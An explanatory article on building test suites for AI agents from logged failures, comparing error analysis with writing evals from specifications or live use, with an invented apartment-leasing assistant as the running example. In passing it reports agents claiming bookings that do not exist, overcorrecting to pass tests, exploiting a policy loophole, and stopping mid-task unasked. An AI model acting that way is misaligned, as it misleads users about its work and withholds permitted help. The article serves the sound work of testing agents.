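# Evaluation suites built from the observed failures of AI agents

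## What a test suite built from agent failures contains

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools. It reads a request, uses its tools to look things up or change records, checks the results, and continues until it has an answer. Companies that run agents usually log these steps, so the logs include the agents' mistakes. Many teams turn those mistakes into tests and rerun them whenever they change the agent. Together the tests form an evaluation (or "eval") suite.

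### One failure, written up as a test

In an invented example, a property company runs an assistant that answers messages from people looking for an apartment. One woman writes that she is moving from another state, can't visit, and would like to see the two-bedroom by video. The assistant calls a tool that lists the available tours, and the tool returns two slots, Thursday at 10:00 and Friday at 15:00, both in person. The assistant then books a "virtual tour" for Thursday through a second tool, which accepts any text in the tour-type field, and tells her to expect a link. The leasing manager, who reads a sample of the logs every week, flags the conversation and notes that the building doesn't offer video tours and that the assistant made this one up.

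The manager read a trace, the complete record of one agent run: messages, model calls, tool calls, retrieved data and final answer. In *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, a guide that grew out of their course for engineers and product managers, Husain and Shankar (2025) include everything from the user's first query to the final response, across every component involved. They also warn that logging software vendors use the word "trace" in different ways.

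The team now writes the test:

```
task:            no-invented-virtual-tour
origin:          trace flagged by the leasing manager
input:           "I'm moving from out of state and can't visit.
                  Could I see the two-bedroom by video this week?"
starting state:  tours on offer: Thu 10:00 in person
                                 Fri 15:00 in person
                 bookings for this renter: none
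graders:
  code-based check:      every booking for this renter matches
                         a tour on offer
  language-model judge:  "The reply tells the renter that the
                         building gives no video tours."
```

This listing is a task, which is one test case with a fixed input and stated success criteria. The vocabulary largely follows *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. A trial is one attempt by the agent at a task, and a task can pass on one trial and fail on the next. A grader is the logic that scores a trial. The code-based check above is a small program that queries the bookings table. The language-model judge sends the trace and the quoted criterion to a model, which returns a verdict.

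One mistake can need two graders because what an agent writes may not match the outcome, which Anthropic defines as the state of the environment when the trial ends. A flight-booking agent can announce a booking while the database holds no reservation. The leasing assistant could promise a video tour and book nothing, which the code-based check would miss, or it could explain that there are no video tours and still leave a bogus entry in the calendar, which the judge could miss. The team would probably require both graders to pass here. For other tasks, a weighted score with a threshold makes more sense, since a support agent that identifies the problem but fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails at once.

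The harness is the prompts, tools, memory and control code around the model that make it act as an agent. (The software that runs the tasks and collects the grades is called an "evaluation harness", but "test runner" is a less confusing name.) A trial always tests the model and the harness together, and the team can repair either. It might add a line about video tours to the prompt, or change the booking tool so that it accepts only tours on the list. Restricting the tool is the more reliable repair, but the code-based check can then never fail, however the model behaves, so only the judge's criterion still tests anything.

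A suite contains many such tasks, usually with one broad purpose. Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks from real failures, reasoning that early changes to an agent have effects large enough to show in a small sample. OpenAI's *Building resilient prompts using an evaluation flywheel* (2025) examines the logs of another apartment-leasing assistant, and its reviewers' notes illustrate what else the invented company's suite might contain. The assistant suggested an unavailable tour time, failed to cancel the old appointment when rescheduling, ran the list of amenities together in one block of text, and sent a broken link to the floor plan. OpenAI sorts such notes into failure types, a step known as error analysis, then builds one grader for formatting and another that compares the availability the model states with a correct value stored beside each example.

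*Your AI Product Needs Evals* (Husain, 2024) describes the test suite for Lucy, an assistant made by Rechat, whose software real estate agents use to manage listings, contacts and appointments. The suite has grown over time to hundreds of code-based checks, which the team keeps updating from new failures. One check searches each reply for the long internal identifiers that the customer database attaches to every record, because Lucy is prompted not to show them to users. Another set covers property searches that should return one listing, several, or none. To test contact management, the team has Lucy create a contact and then look it up, and anything other than exactly one result counts as a failure. Rechat had a language model write many of the test inputs, fifty at a time, instead of taking them from logs. Even a suite that a team revises after every observed failure can therefore contain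 a good deal of guesswork about what users will ask.

### Regression suites and capability suites

A team's expectations for a task depend on how well the agent currently does on it. A regression suite holds tasks the agent should keep passing, and the team reruns it after each change to detect lost behaviour. Anthropic says its pass rate should be nearly 100%, so that any drop indicates that something has broken. A capability suite measures improvement, so it holds tasks the agent often fails, and its pass rate should start low. Descript, which makes a video-editing agent, runs both kinds of suite.

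Tasks move from the capability suite to the regression suite, which Anthropic calls graduating. Suppose the leasing assistant also struggles to find one tour time for three roommates with clashing calendars. That task belongs in the capability suite while the team works on it. Once the assistant passes it almost every time, the task is of little further use for measuring progress, so the team moves it to the regression suite to detect whether the assistant later loses the ability. The virtual-tour task would probably move within days, since one line in the prompt may be enough to fix the failure.

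A course page from Anthropic gives an example of a regression suite at an insurer. The agent is a coding assistant that takes its standing instructions from a file in the code repository. In one task, the agent has to add debug logging to the part of the website that reports the status of a claim. Each trial starts from the code as it stood just before a human-approved version of that change, and five code-based checks grade the result. Somebody then shortens the instruction file and removes a line against logging whole responses. The line looks redundant because other safeguards already keep fields marked as personal data out of the logs. When the suite runs automatically on the proposed edit, the agent now logs the whole response, including a customer's name and phone number in a free-text field that nobody had marked as personal. One of the five checks fails, which blocks the edit, and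 the line is restored.

The course example is tidy, but it is a fair reason to check the actual log output as well as the policy script, which passed. The same page says the team responsible for each production incident should write a test for it and keep that test in the suite permanently.

Husain and Shankar are wary of the target of nearly 100%. They argue that a team that passes all its tests is probably not challenging its system enough, and that a 70% pass rate may be more meaningful. Separating the two kinds of suite resolves much of this conflict, because 70% is sensible for tasks that are meant to be hard but alarming for tasks the agent used to pass. Some disagreement remains, because Husain called the pass rate a product decision that depends on which failures a company will tolerate, and he was writing about checks that run on every code change, which include regression tests.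 An assistant that occasionally formats a list badly may be good enough to ship, but few companies would tolerate one that occasionally leaks phone numbers.

### How such a suite differs from a public benchmark

Public benchmarks are also collections of tasks with graders. SWE-bench Verified, for example, gives coding agents problems reported in popular open-source Python projects and runs each project's tests on the proposed solution. Researchers choose a benchmark's tasks, and its users mostly want to compare models.

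OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) makes the same distinction between "frontier evals", which OpenAI's researchers use to measure models across many fields, and "contextual evals", which are for one product or workflow. The company uses dozens of contextual evals internally. It wants domain experts to share ownership of them with technical staff. For example, salespeople should help define a good result for a system that turns incoming emails into sales demonstrations. The leasing manager has that role in the invented case, since she knows that her building gives no video tours and a benchmark author could not.

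A benchmark score can help the property company pick a model, while its own suite helps it decide whether to release Tuesday's change to the prompt or move to a newer version of the model it already uses. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* says that different snapshots within one family of models can produce different results, so it recommends fixing the version in production and having a suite ready for upgrades. Anthropic claims that teams with evals can adopt a new model in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing. It is plausible that evals speed up adoption, but Anthropic bases the claim on its own and its customers' experience and gives no supporting figures.

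A score on a private suite means very little to outsiders. If one landlord's assistant passes 90% of its tasks and another's passes 70%, the second landlord may have written harder tasks. The score also doesn't estimate how often the agent fails in live use. The team picked tasks where something had gone wrong, so an assistant failing ten out of forty doesn't mean it gives a quarter of renters a bad answer. Measuring the live failure rate requires grading a representative sample of live traces.

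### The habit that agent teams borrowed

Programmers were turning failures into tests long before language-model agents existed. The developers of SQLite, a widely used database library, do not consider a reported bug fixed until they have added tests that would exhibit it, and over the years this rule has given them thousands of tests. Course notes from MIT also recommend keeping the input that triggered a bug as a test case, for two reasons. A good test exposes a bug, and every test of this kind has done so in at least one version of the program. The mistake may also be an easy one to make, since somebody has already made it. The software blog Made of Bugs compares the result to a ratchet because the program tends to become more correct over time and stay that way. The conditions it lists for this include that the desired behaviour stays fairly constant and that the tests pass on every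 change.

Both conditions are harder to establish for agents, beginning with the requirement that the test pass after the repair. When an ordinary test fails before a repair and passes after it, that is decent evidence that the repair worked, because a program normally does the same thing when given the same input. A language model, however, can answer the same message differently each time. If the leasing assistant invents a virtual tour only occasionally, one clean trial after the prompt change shows very little, so teams run several trials of each task. Similarly, if a task passes on Monday and fails on Wednesday, the cause may be a regression or only bad luck. SQLite's rule about when a bug counts as fixed therefore has no exact equivalent for agents, and a team has to decide how many passes it will accept as a fix.

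Tests are also hard to write when many answers are acceptable. SQLite's developers can check millions of queries by running them on several other database engines and verifying that all return the same results, but a reply to a renter can't be checked this way. The assistant could offer her the Friday slot in case her plans change, suggest that a friend visit in her place, send the floor plan, or put her in touch with the leasing office. A test that compared its reply with a single reference answer would reject most of these. Checking the agent's steps has a similar drawback. Anthropic found that tests requiring a particular sequence of tool calls are too brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches the test's designers hadn't thought of. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task as written because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that, by Anthropic's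 account, gave the user a better result. Language-model judges are used largely because acceptable answers vary so much, but they also make errors.

The condition about constant behaviour is the easiest to forget. If the property company starts giving video tours next spring, an assistant that gives renters correct information will fail the task in the listing until somebody edits it.

### Where practitioners disagree

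Husain and Shankar recommend writing tests for errors found in traces, and they generally advise against writing tests ahead of features, except for narrow rules such as never mentioning a competitor. Anthropic also draws tasks from real failures, but it recommends "eval-driven development" as well, where a team builds tests for a planned ability before the agent has it. OpenAI's guide for businesses likewise has teams start by writing down what the system is for, and both companies want evidence from live use, such as monitoring and experiments on real users, alongside the suite. Another approach is to automate the path from failure to fix. OpenAI's leasing example passes the reviewers' notes and the graders to a tool that rewrites the prompt, and OpenAI's *Self-Evolving Agents* automates a loop of graders, evals and retraining. These views differ on whether a team can reproduce a logged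 failure under test conditions, and whether the graders, especially language-model judges, reach the same verdict as the expert. They also differ on whether a pass means that the user got what they meant, and whether a fix tuned to known failures works on new cases or is overfitted, improving the agent only on the tasks the team already had.

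## The case for writing tests only for failures that have been seen

Hamel Husain, a consultant who helps companies build AI products, and Shreya Shankar, who teaches a course on evals with him, tell teams in *AI Evals* (2026), the current edition of their guide, to write tests for "errors you discover, not errors you imagine". They argue that programmers can usually predict how ordinary software will break, but a language model can fail in unlimited ways, so a list of likely failures written in advance will miss much of what goes wrong. For example, a property company that guesses might spend a week testing whether its leasing assistant is rude to renters, which never happens, and miss that it books tours that don't exist.

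Some errors are so serious that a company wants a test before one ever reaches a user. Husain and Shankar accept such a test if the team has triggered the error at least once by red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking its own agent. If an employee coaxed the property company's assistant into revealing one tenant's rent to another, for example, the company could add a test for that error. This requirement limits tests for speculative failures, although a half-hearted attack that fails is a poor reason to skip the test.

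Husain and Shankar also object to ready-made metrics, such as the helpfulness and coherence scores that come with many evaluation products. In *A Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, Husain (2025) recalls teams that celebrated a 10% rise in their helpfulness score while their users still struggled with basic tasks. He and Shankar would use such scores only to find traces worth reading.

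### Choosing the traces

Husain and Shankar use error analysis to find failures. Someone reads traces, notes what went wrong, groups the notes into failure types and counts them. They report that error analysis and evaluation took 60–80% of development time on their projects, and that most of that effort went into understanding failures. A team that reads the wrong traces can therefore waste a lot of time.

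A random sample gives every trace an equal chance of being chosen, but a small one can miss rare failures. Stratified sampling divides the traces into groups, such as those from current tenants and those from people looking for an apartment, and draws some from each so that small groups are included. Reviewers can also look at outliers, like a conversation with forty messages or a dozen tool calls, though an extreme value may have nothing to do with quality. User complaints lead quickly to real failures but miss those nobody reports. For example, a renter who receives the wrong list of amenities may never find out.

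Teams can also use an existing grader to pick out suspicious traces, but the selection will be biased toward problems the grader already detects. Husain and Shankar recommend exploring broadly at first and searching more narrowly later, with some random traces in every batch.

Suppose the property company follows this advice and picks 100 conversations from the past month. It draws 50 at random and adds 20 from current tenants, who write less often than prospective renters. Another 15 are unusually long, and the last 15 come from people who complained. The team can use only the 50 random conversations to estimate how often the assistant fails.

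A new product has no conversations to sample, so a team may have to generate some. For Rechat's Lucy, Husain had a language model write requests for combinations of feature (property search, scheduling), scenario (such as no matching listing) and type of client (a first-time buyer, an investor). Rechat kept a test database of listings known to trigger the different scenarios. He and Shankar now treat invented requests as a way to get started, or to test a known failure that is rare in real data. They warn that such requests can't show how common a failure is, and that language models often miss the quirks of specialised documents such as medical records.

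### Writing notes and grouping them

The reviewer writes a short free-form note on whatever looks wrong, a practice that qualitative researchers call open coding. The leasing manager's notes might look like this:

```
trace 07   asked to move Friday tour to Saturday; now has both
trace 12   text message full of asterisks and square brackets
trace 31   "two weeks from Friday" booked for this Friday
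trace 58   asked if ferrets are OK; "I'll check on that", never did
```

She works without a detailed list of criteria. Husain and Shankar think that reviewers with a checklist focus on it and overlook everything else, and they expect the criteria to change as she reads (Shankar and her co-authors named this criteria drift). In their example, a support agent follows company policy by passing refund requests to a human, and the reviewer realises how frustrating this is for customers only after reading several conversations.

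The manager also doesn't stop to look for causes. She notes missing features as well as the model's mistakes, since an assistant that can't look up a tracking link still fails the customer. In *How to Master AI Evals*, a 2025 podcast episode in which Husain demonstrates the method, he estimates that a reviewer who knows the system prompt can scan a trace in about 30 seconds. That may be realistic for short text conversations, but a trace from an agent that worked for an hour would take far longer.

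In *Why is "error analysis" so important in AI evals* (2025), Husain and Shankar suggest that beginners note only the first failure in each trace, because an early error often causes the later ones. Another podcast, How I AI, describes a conversation that began with a renter asking "What's up to four month rent?" The assistant took this as a question about rent specials when it should have asked what he meant, and the misunderstanding affected the rest of the conversation. If a reviewer wrote separate notes on five of the later replies, the same mistake would be counted five times.

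However, the shortcut undercounts failures that usually come late in a conversation, because they often follow an earlier one. In one trace from Husain's demonstration, the assistant offers a virtual tour that doesn't exist, then later makes a largely unrelated error by booking a second tour when it should have moved the first. A strict first-failure rule would leave out the double booking. Husain noted both errors, and the written advice also allows reviewers to record every independent failure if they have time.

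For agents with many steps, Husain and Shankar suggest counting failures in a table, with a row for each last successful step and a column for each first failed step. In their example, an agent answers questions by writing database queries. Twelve of its failures occurred between writing a query and running it, and only two at another point, so a developer would know where to look first.

The next step, known as axial coding, is to group the notes into failure types. A language model can propose the groups, as Claude did in the demonstration, but the results need editing. Shankar complained that she wouldn't know how to apply a label like "temporal issues", and suggested something closer to "date formatting error". She has a good test for a label, which is whether a colleague who hadn't seen the notes could use it correctly. She also recommends a "none of the above" option when a model assigns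 notes to types, because notes that end up there may belong to a type the team has missed.

### When to stop reading

The team counts the notes under each type (Husain uses a spreadsheet) and keeps reading until new traces stop revealing new failure types or changing the existing ones. Qualitative researchers call this point theoretical saturation. In July 2025 Husain and Shankar set a minimum of about 100 traces as a rule of thumb. In *How many examples do I need for an eval?* (2026), they keep that number but let a coding agent do some of the searching. A person reads at least the first 30 traces unaided, because the agent's guesses could bias the person's judgment. The agent then looks for similar failures in the other traces, and the person accepts or rejects each suggestion.

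A hundred traces are enough to find the common failures but not the rare ones. A random sample of 100 will miss a failure that affects 3% of conversations only about 5% of the time, but it will miss one that affects 1% about 37% of the time. A reviewer who has found nothing new in her last 30 random traces might reasonably stop, but as many as one conversation in ten could still contain a failure type that she hasn't seen. If an agent chose those 30 for their resemblance to known failures, finding nothing new is even weaker evidence that there is little left to find.

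After the first pass, Husain and Shankar recommend reviewing at least 100 fresh traces whenever the agent changes significantly, typically every two to four weeks, and reading 10 to 20 traces a week in between. Continued review gives a rare failure more chances to appear, although some users will encounter it before reviewers do.

### One expert and two labels

For most small and medium-sized companies, Husain and Shankar want a single domain expert to have the final word on what counts as a failure. They call this person a "benevolent dictator". The expert might be a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a lawyer for a tool that analyses contracts. Other people can contribute, but having one decision-maker saves the team from long arguments over labels. If a company thinks it needs five experts to judge one conversation, Husain and Shankar suspect that the product's scope is too broad.

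They also oppose outsourcing the labelling, because an outside firm's staff won't know what the product's users expect. This objection doesn't apply to hiring an expert. AnkiHub, which makes study material for medical students, employed fourth-year medical students to judge its system's answers. The expert should see the results of the agent's actions along with the conversation, so that the leasing manager, for example, can tell whether an appointment has been made without interpreting a log of tool calls.

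A team with a single labeller can't tell whether another competent person would disagree with the labels. Anthropic defines a good task as one on which two domain experts would independently reach the same verdict, and such a team can't check this. Husain himself has been less strict about using one labeller. In his *Field Guide to Rapidly Improving AI Products*, he praises teams that reconcile stakeholders' differing criteria instead of imposing a single standard. In the newsletter announcing it, he also says that several developers at Nurture Boss, his main example, split up the note-taking to finish it faster.

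A sensible compromise would be to have a second person label about 30 of the same traces without seeing the expert's answers. Husain and Shankar recommend this for larger organisations with several labellers. They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement expected by chance, and then rewrite the rule behind each dispute. With so few traces, a small company could do this too, and the expert could still settle the disputes.

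Each label is pass or fail. Husain and Shankar dislike five-point scales because people disagree on the difference between a 3 and a 4, and because undecided reviewers tend to choose the middle score. A company also eventually needs a cut-off to decide whether to ship the new version. To measure gradual progress, Husain and Shankar divide a quality into several pass-or-fail checks, such as whether each of five expected facts appears in the answer. This is close to the partial credit that Anthropic favours for support agents.

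The claim that rating scales require larger samples than pass-or-fail labels is doubtful as a general rule. If reviewers use a scale consistently, reducing it to two values discards information, and the team will usually need more examples to detect the same improvement. The stronger arguments for pass-or-fail labels are speed and consistency.

### Deciding which failures get a test

A team doesn't have to write a test for every failure type it finds. Many failures occur because nobody gave the model the relevant instruction, such as to keep its replies short, and Husain and Shankar would correct the prompt before building any test. If code can detect the error, a check takes little work and is probably worth having. A language-model judge takes much more work, because it needs at least 100 labelled examples and weekly maintenance. Husain and Shankar therefore reserve it for failures that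 persist after the obvious repairs and that the team expects to work on repeatedly.

In the invented leasing case, the manager finds a failure in 44 of the 100 traces. She records the first one in each, and the team sorts them as follows:

| Failure type | All 100 traces | The 50 random traces | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescheduling leaves the old booking in place | 12 | 3 | Repair the booking tool; code-based check that one booking remains |
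| No handover to staff when the assistant can't help | 9 | 4 | Edit the prompt; consider a judge if the failure persists |
| Web formatting in text messages | 8 | 5 | Edit the prompt; code-based check for asterisks and square brackets |
| Offers a video tour | 5 | 1 | Edit the prompt; code-based check that bookings match the tours on offer |
| Misreads dates such as "two weeks from Friday" | 5 | 2 | Put today's date in the prompt; code-based check of the booked date |
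| Ignores something the renter asked for | 3 | 1 | Wait for more cases |
| Dead link to the floor plan | 2 | 1 | Replace the link; no test |

Rescheduling failures rank first overall, mostly because double bookings generate complaints, which the team deliberately included. Among the random traces, formatting failures are more common. Three rescheduling failures in 50 traces are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 1% to 17%, so the team can't tell which type is really more frequent. It also has to consider harm. Stray asterisks look careless, but a double booking leaves an employee waiting for someone who isn't coming, and other renters can't use the slot.

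Four of the seven types get a code-based check straight away. The video-tour task from the previous section also had a language-model judge, which was premature by Husain and Shankar's standard. The team should correct the prompt, keep the check on bookings, and add the judge only if the assistant still promises video tours.

The handover problem is harder to solve. Two weeks after the prompt change, the manager reads 40 new conversations in which the assistant couldn't help, and in six of them it still failed to pass the renter to a colleague. This failure probably justifies a judge. Code can detect whether a handover happened, but deciding whether one was needed takes judgment, since some renters only want to hear that the answer is no.

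Labelling examples for that judge will take a while. Husain and Shankar ask for 100 to 200 per failure type, ideally with 30 to 50 failures in the set used to refine the judge and another 30 to 50 in the set for the final check. At the 8% rate in the random traces (4 of 50), the manager would have to read about 750 to 1,250 random conversations to find those 60 to 100 failures. She would do better to search for likely cases, such as replies containing "I'll check on that". Because each judge takes this much work, a small team might want only one or two.

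Each grader should also look for one failure. Husain (2026) tried a tool from Anthropic on conversations from an apartment leasing assistant, and it recommended a test of call transfers before he had read any of the conversations. He objected that he couldn't yet know whether transfers were a problem worth testing. The tool then built a grader that checked for four errors at once, three of which he thought code could check. When an example fails such a grader, the team learns very little about what to repair. To get one overall figure, a team can run separate graders and calculate the share of examples that pass them all.

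Tests don't have to stay in the suite forever. If every example passes an expensive judge, Husain and Shankar would make the judge stricter, or else run it every couple of weeks or retire it. A cheap code-based check can keep running on every change. Anthropic's course page, by contrast, recommends permanently keeping a test for every production incident. The choice between these policies should probably depend on what the grader costs and how serious the failure would be. Husain and Shankar make an exception for a legal assistant that might disclose confidential information, and would run that judge before each release even if every example passes.

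A suite consisting only of observed failures can make the agent overcorrect. If every handover task requires the assistant to call a colleague, the easiest way to pass is to hand over every conversation. Anthropic met this problem when it built web search tests for its Claude app, and included questions the model should answer from memory as well as questions it should look up. Husain and Shankar's slogan omits this, but their fuller advice allows for it. They want every condition in a code-based check to have examples that should pass and examples that should fail, and they include important workflows in the rerun set alongside confirmed failures.

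### What teams have reported

Rechat's experience with Lucy, which Husain described in March 2024, predates the slogan and fits it only partly. Prompt changes improved Lucy quickly at first, but progress stalled as it gained features. Fixing one failure produced others, and the prompts became long and unwieldy as the team tried to cover every special case. The team responded by writing its code-based checks, reading traces and labelling them good or bad. But Husain also told readers at the time that they could make educated guesses about user behaviour before they had real data. He reports that later fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) resolved many failures that prompt changes could not. He gives no overall before-and-after figure for Lucy.

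The example Husain and Shankar now use most in teaching is Nurture Boss, which makes an assistant for apartment managers. Husain and the company wrote notes on the assistant's conversations, had a language model group them, and counted the problems in each group. Awkward conversation flow, failure to hand over to a human, and trouble with rescheduling made up over 60% of the problems. The assistant also failed 66% of the time when users gave dates like "two weeks from now". The team wrote tests for these cases, and the success rate rose from 33% to 95%.

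That is a large gain on a problem that a generic helpfulness score would probably have missed. But Husain doesn't say how many cases the percentages are based on, and the team appears to have measured the improvement on tests it had written for that purpose. In the later demonstration, using anonymised data from the same company, he found about 40 errors in 100 traces. One was the double-booked virtual tour, a combination that a team would be unlikely to think of in advance.

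Descript, which makes the video-editing agent, built its suite from real user projects. In *Evals for subjective, stateful agents*, a session at Anthropic's developer conference, Zhu and Arasanipalai (2026) reported that the suite can replay those projects after a model change and return results on quality, cost, speed and errors in under six hours. Signs of user dissatisfaction now guide its development. According to Anthropic, however, Descript's product team defined the judges' criteria, and the company organised its evals around three requirements for a good edit (don't break things, do what I asked, do it well). Descript therefore tests on real projects but judges the results partly by standards it could have written before seeing any failures.

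Anthropic's advice to begin with 20 to 50 tasks from real failures is similar but requires much less reading. A team with a live product can take failures from its bug tracker and support queue, starting with those that affect users most. This is probably the better option for a team with two days to spare. However, it misses failures that nobody reported. The invented virtual tour, for example, might have stayed hidden until the renter was waiting for her link.

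Husain and Shankar have a commercial interest in the method. Willison (2025), a software developer who warmly recommends their guide, notes that they charge for their course, and the guide includes discount codes for it. Lenny's Newsletter's *Why AI evals are the hottest new skill for product builders*, which accompanied a 2025 podcast interview with them, says they had trained over 2,000 people, and the 2026 edition of the guide says more than 5,000. But teaching so many engineers must have shown them a wide range of products, and they warn readers that these are "sharp opinions" about what works in most cases.

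The evidence still consists of practitioners' accounts of their own projects. Husain worked with both Rechat and Nurture Boss, and Descript presented its results at a supplier's conference. None of these accounts compares a team that used error analysis with a similar team that wrote its tests from a specification or spent the same hours improving the prompt. The Nurture Boss team might have fixed its date handling just as well after a few complaints. The cases do show that reading 100 conversations, which would take less than an hour at 30 seconds each, can reveal serious failures that a company didn't know about.

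## The case for starting from stated goals or from live use

Error analysis requires traces, which don't exist for a feature that hasn't been built yet. Anthropic's answer is to write the tests first, from a statement of what the feature should do. Other teams give an early version to users, often their own staff, and fix whatever those users complain about or stop using. Both approaches have serious defenders, but teams using each have still shipped bad releases.

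### Writing the test before the feature

Suppose the property company wants its assistant to let renters hold an apartment for 24 hours while they decide, and the specification is one sentence long. Anthropic points out that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how the agent should handle unusual cases. For example, a renter who already holds apartment 4A might ask to hold 4B as well. One engineer assumes the new hold replaces the old one, while the other assumes the renter can have both. Either could build the feature without noticing the disagreement. But whoever writes a code-based check has to specify which holds should exist in the database at the end of the trial, so they must ask the leasing manager.

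The best argument for eval-driven development is probably that writing a test makes the team state its expectations, which helps even if the test never catches a bug. Anthropic says that teams can otherwise waste weeks on features that work in early testing but fall short of expectations nobody had stated.

Early in a project, a team can easily turn its requirements into tasks. If it waits, it has to reverse-engineer them from a live system, which is harder. If the assistant has for six months let renters hold two apartments, the logs will show the behavior but not whether anyone decided to allow it, and some renters may already be relying on it.

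Teams can also use tests for planned features to decide when to release them. Anthropic often builds features that work only "well enough" today, as bets on what models will be able to do in a few months. It reruns the capability suite for these features on each new model to see which bets were right. This works only if the tasks are difficult in ways that reveal a new model's gains. Qodo, a code-review startup, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its single-attempt coding tests missed the model's gains on longer work. Qodo had to develop new tests to see the improvement.

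A score of zero is also ambiguous. Anthropic warns that when a frontier model fails every one of many trials, the task is usually broken. But a team will see the same result if it tests an ability its agent doesn't have yet. Anthropic's safeguard is a reference solution, a known working answer that passes all the graders. For the apartment hold, an employee could enter the correct hold by hand and confirm that the check passes. That would prove the task is solvable, although renters may still ask for something different.

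Ankur Goyal, who runs the evaluation software company Braintrust, goes further than Anthropic. In *Evals are the new PRD*, an interview with Aakash, he argues that an eval is the modern form of the product requirements document (PRD), the specification a product manager gives engineers. Engineers can ignore a document, but running an eval shows them whether the software meets the requirements. He also expects good evals to outlast whichever models and agent frameworks are current.

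Goyal sells tools for this, but he concedes that software often passes the eval and is still bad, and says the product manager then has to improve the eval. To do that, someone has to look at what the agent did and write a test for what went wrong, which is where Husain and Shankar would have started.

### What remains of the disagreement

Husain and Shankar answer "Generally no" when asked whether teams should practise eval-driven development. They cite the unpredictability of language models, and they worry that a team will get stuck deciding what to evaluate and then spend its effort on metrics that don't affect quality. In *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, Husain and Shankar (2026) still complain that evaluation tools push teams toward fully automated evals before anyone has looked at the data.

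Criteria drift is another reason to wait. The leasing manager might first ask for replies that confirm the hold and say when it expires. After reading a reply that mentions the deadline four times, she might realise that she also wants the assistant not to pressure anyone. She probably wouldn't have thought of that rule at a planning meeting.

The two positions overlap a good deal in practice. Anthropic turns user-reported failures into tasks for any product that is already live. Husain and Shankar tell teams without data to start from "failure hypotheses", which means using the product heavily, guessing where it will break, and generating requests aimed at those weak points. The team then runs these requests through the agent and decides what to grade after seeing what went wrong, whereas eval-driven development would have it write the graders beforehand too.

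The better starting point probably depends on the grader. A database check on whether apartment 4A is still on hold takes minutes to write and requires no subjective judgment, so a team can easily write it before building the feature. A language-model judge that decides whether a reply is too pushy needs labelled examples, which don't exist until the agent has replied to someone, so a team that writes the judge in advance has to guess what counts as too pushy. Anthropic's general preference for code-based checks, with language-model judges only where necessary, is consistent with this.

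It is unclear how much a team loses by starting late. Anthropic says evals get harder to build the longer a team waits, but one of its own examples, Bolt, started only after its agent was widely used and built its evaluation system within three months.

### Letting users find the faults

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, is the best-known example of an agent built largely from live use. In Latent Space's *Claude Code*, an interview from May 2025, Boris Cherny and Cat Wu of the Claude Code team discussed the features added since its launch that February. Users had asked for several of them, including a tool that fetches web pages and the keyboard commands of Vim, a text editor. The team also let the agent edit files without asking permission each time, because many users trusted it and wanted to leave it working.

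Wu made a more general argument the following year in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, an interview published by Willison (2026). She said product managers used to spend about six months getting agreement on a thorough specification before anyone wrote code. Now a team can go from idea to working feature in perhaps a week. When building is this quick, a team may learn more by giving colleagues a rough version than by discussing what success would look like. Good evals are still slow to make, and Wu thinks the time and skill they take hold customers back more than any lack of tools.

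The Claude Code team gives new features to Anthropic's staff and some early customers before anyone else. It releases a feature more widely only if it meets minimums for active users and retention (how many people keep using it). This is a tougher test than asking colleagues for their opinion, since people can be polite about a feature and still stop using it.

Live use can also reveal demand that the team hadn't understood. Claude Code's remote control lets people use a phone to direct a session running on their laptop. Wu didn't see the need for it, because she started her own tasks directly on the phone. After the release, people told her that every night they plugged in the laptop, locked the screen and carried on from the couch. If Wu had written the goals for remote control before the release, she would probably have left out its main use.

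Some design choices are hard to test except in live use. Thariq Shihipar, Wu's colleague, who introduced the tool that lets Claude ask the user a question, says it is difficult to evaluate, partly because people's preferences differ. One programmer wants to be consulted about a file name while another wants to come back to finished work, so a grader that enforced either preference would be wrong for some users.

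A company with enough traffic can run an A/B test, in which some users get the new version while others keep the old one, and compare the results. Anthropic values these tests because they measure what happens to users, such as whether people finish a task or come back. But the tests take days or weeks and often don't show why the results differ.

Tests run without users can be a poor substitute for live use. According to the description of a talk by Catasta and Moran (2026), *Evaluating and improving Replit Agent at scale*, most teams can't build evals that predict how a model will perform in production, though the description gives no figure. Replit, whose agent builds apps, responded to this problem by combining live measurements with a benchmark that scores whether the generated app works.

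### The dispute over Claude Code

In 2025 a claim spread on social media that the Claude Code team didn't use evals. This caused some trouble for people who had been promoting evals at work. Aakash heard the same day from one whose boss had brought up the claim. The most detailed responses came from opponents of the claim who sell evaluation courses or software, so those responses are a poor guide to what its supporters believed.

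Goyal called the tweet "factually incorrect". Anthropic's staff use Claude Code and report whether it solves their problems, and he counts such informal trials, or "vibe checks", as evals. But he admitted that he didn't know whether the team also had a quantified process. His definition also makes it almost impossible to prove that a team does no evals, because any team that tries its own product would be doing them.

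Shankar and Husain replied on the Lenny's Newsletter podcast. According to the podcast's summary, they think the popular "you don't need evals" stance is misleading. They stressed the particular context of Claude Code and argued that dogfooding (having staff use the product) isn't enough for most AI products.

The team's own statements support a weaker version of the claim, namely that it had few evals and added them late, rather than having none. Shihipar told Willison that when he introduced the question tool they had "fewer evals" and relied heavily on dogfooding. Anthropic says that Claude Code began with fast changes based on feedback from employees and outside users. Evals came later, first for narrow behaviours such as concision and file edits, then for more complex ones such as over-engineering. Neither account is dated precisely enough to establish which evals existed when the tweet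 appeared.

By July 2026 the team had thousands of evals for auto mode alone, Wu said. In auto mode, a second model checks Claude Code's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. When a code change causes an incident, the team adds it to the tests for its automated code reviewer. The team also ranks user complaints and writes evals for them in that order. Users complained, for instance, that Claude told them it was time to go to sleep, or stopped after two parts of a five-part job to ask whether to continue. Even with these evals, Wu didn't claim to be fully confident that a prompt change improves the product.

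The team that people cited as proof that evals were unnecessary now writes many evals from observed failures, much as Husain and Shankar recommend, though it starts from complaints instead of a sample of traces.

Goyal's more useful point is about the distance between developers and users. Claude Code's engineers build a tool for other engineers, inside the company that trains the model, so they have good intuitions about what users want. Goyal contrasts this with healthcare. His parents are doctors, and he understands almost nothing when they talk about work. The property company is closer to the healthcare case. Its programmers can pretend to be renters, but they don't bear the consequences when the assistant confirms the wrong day and a renter arrives at a locked building.

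### Three changes that made Claude Code worse

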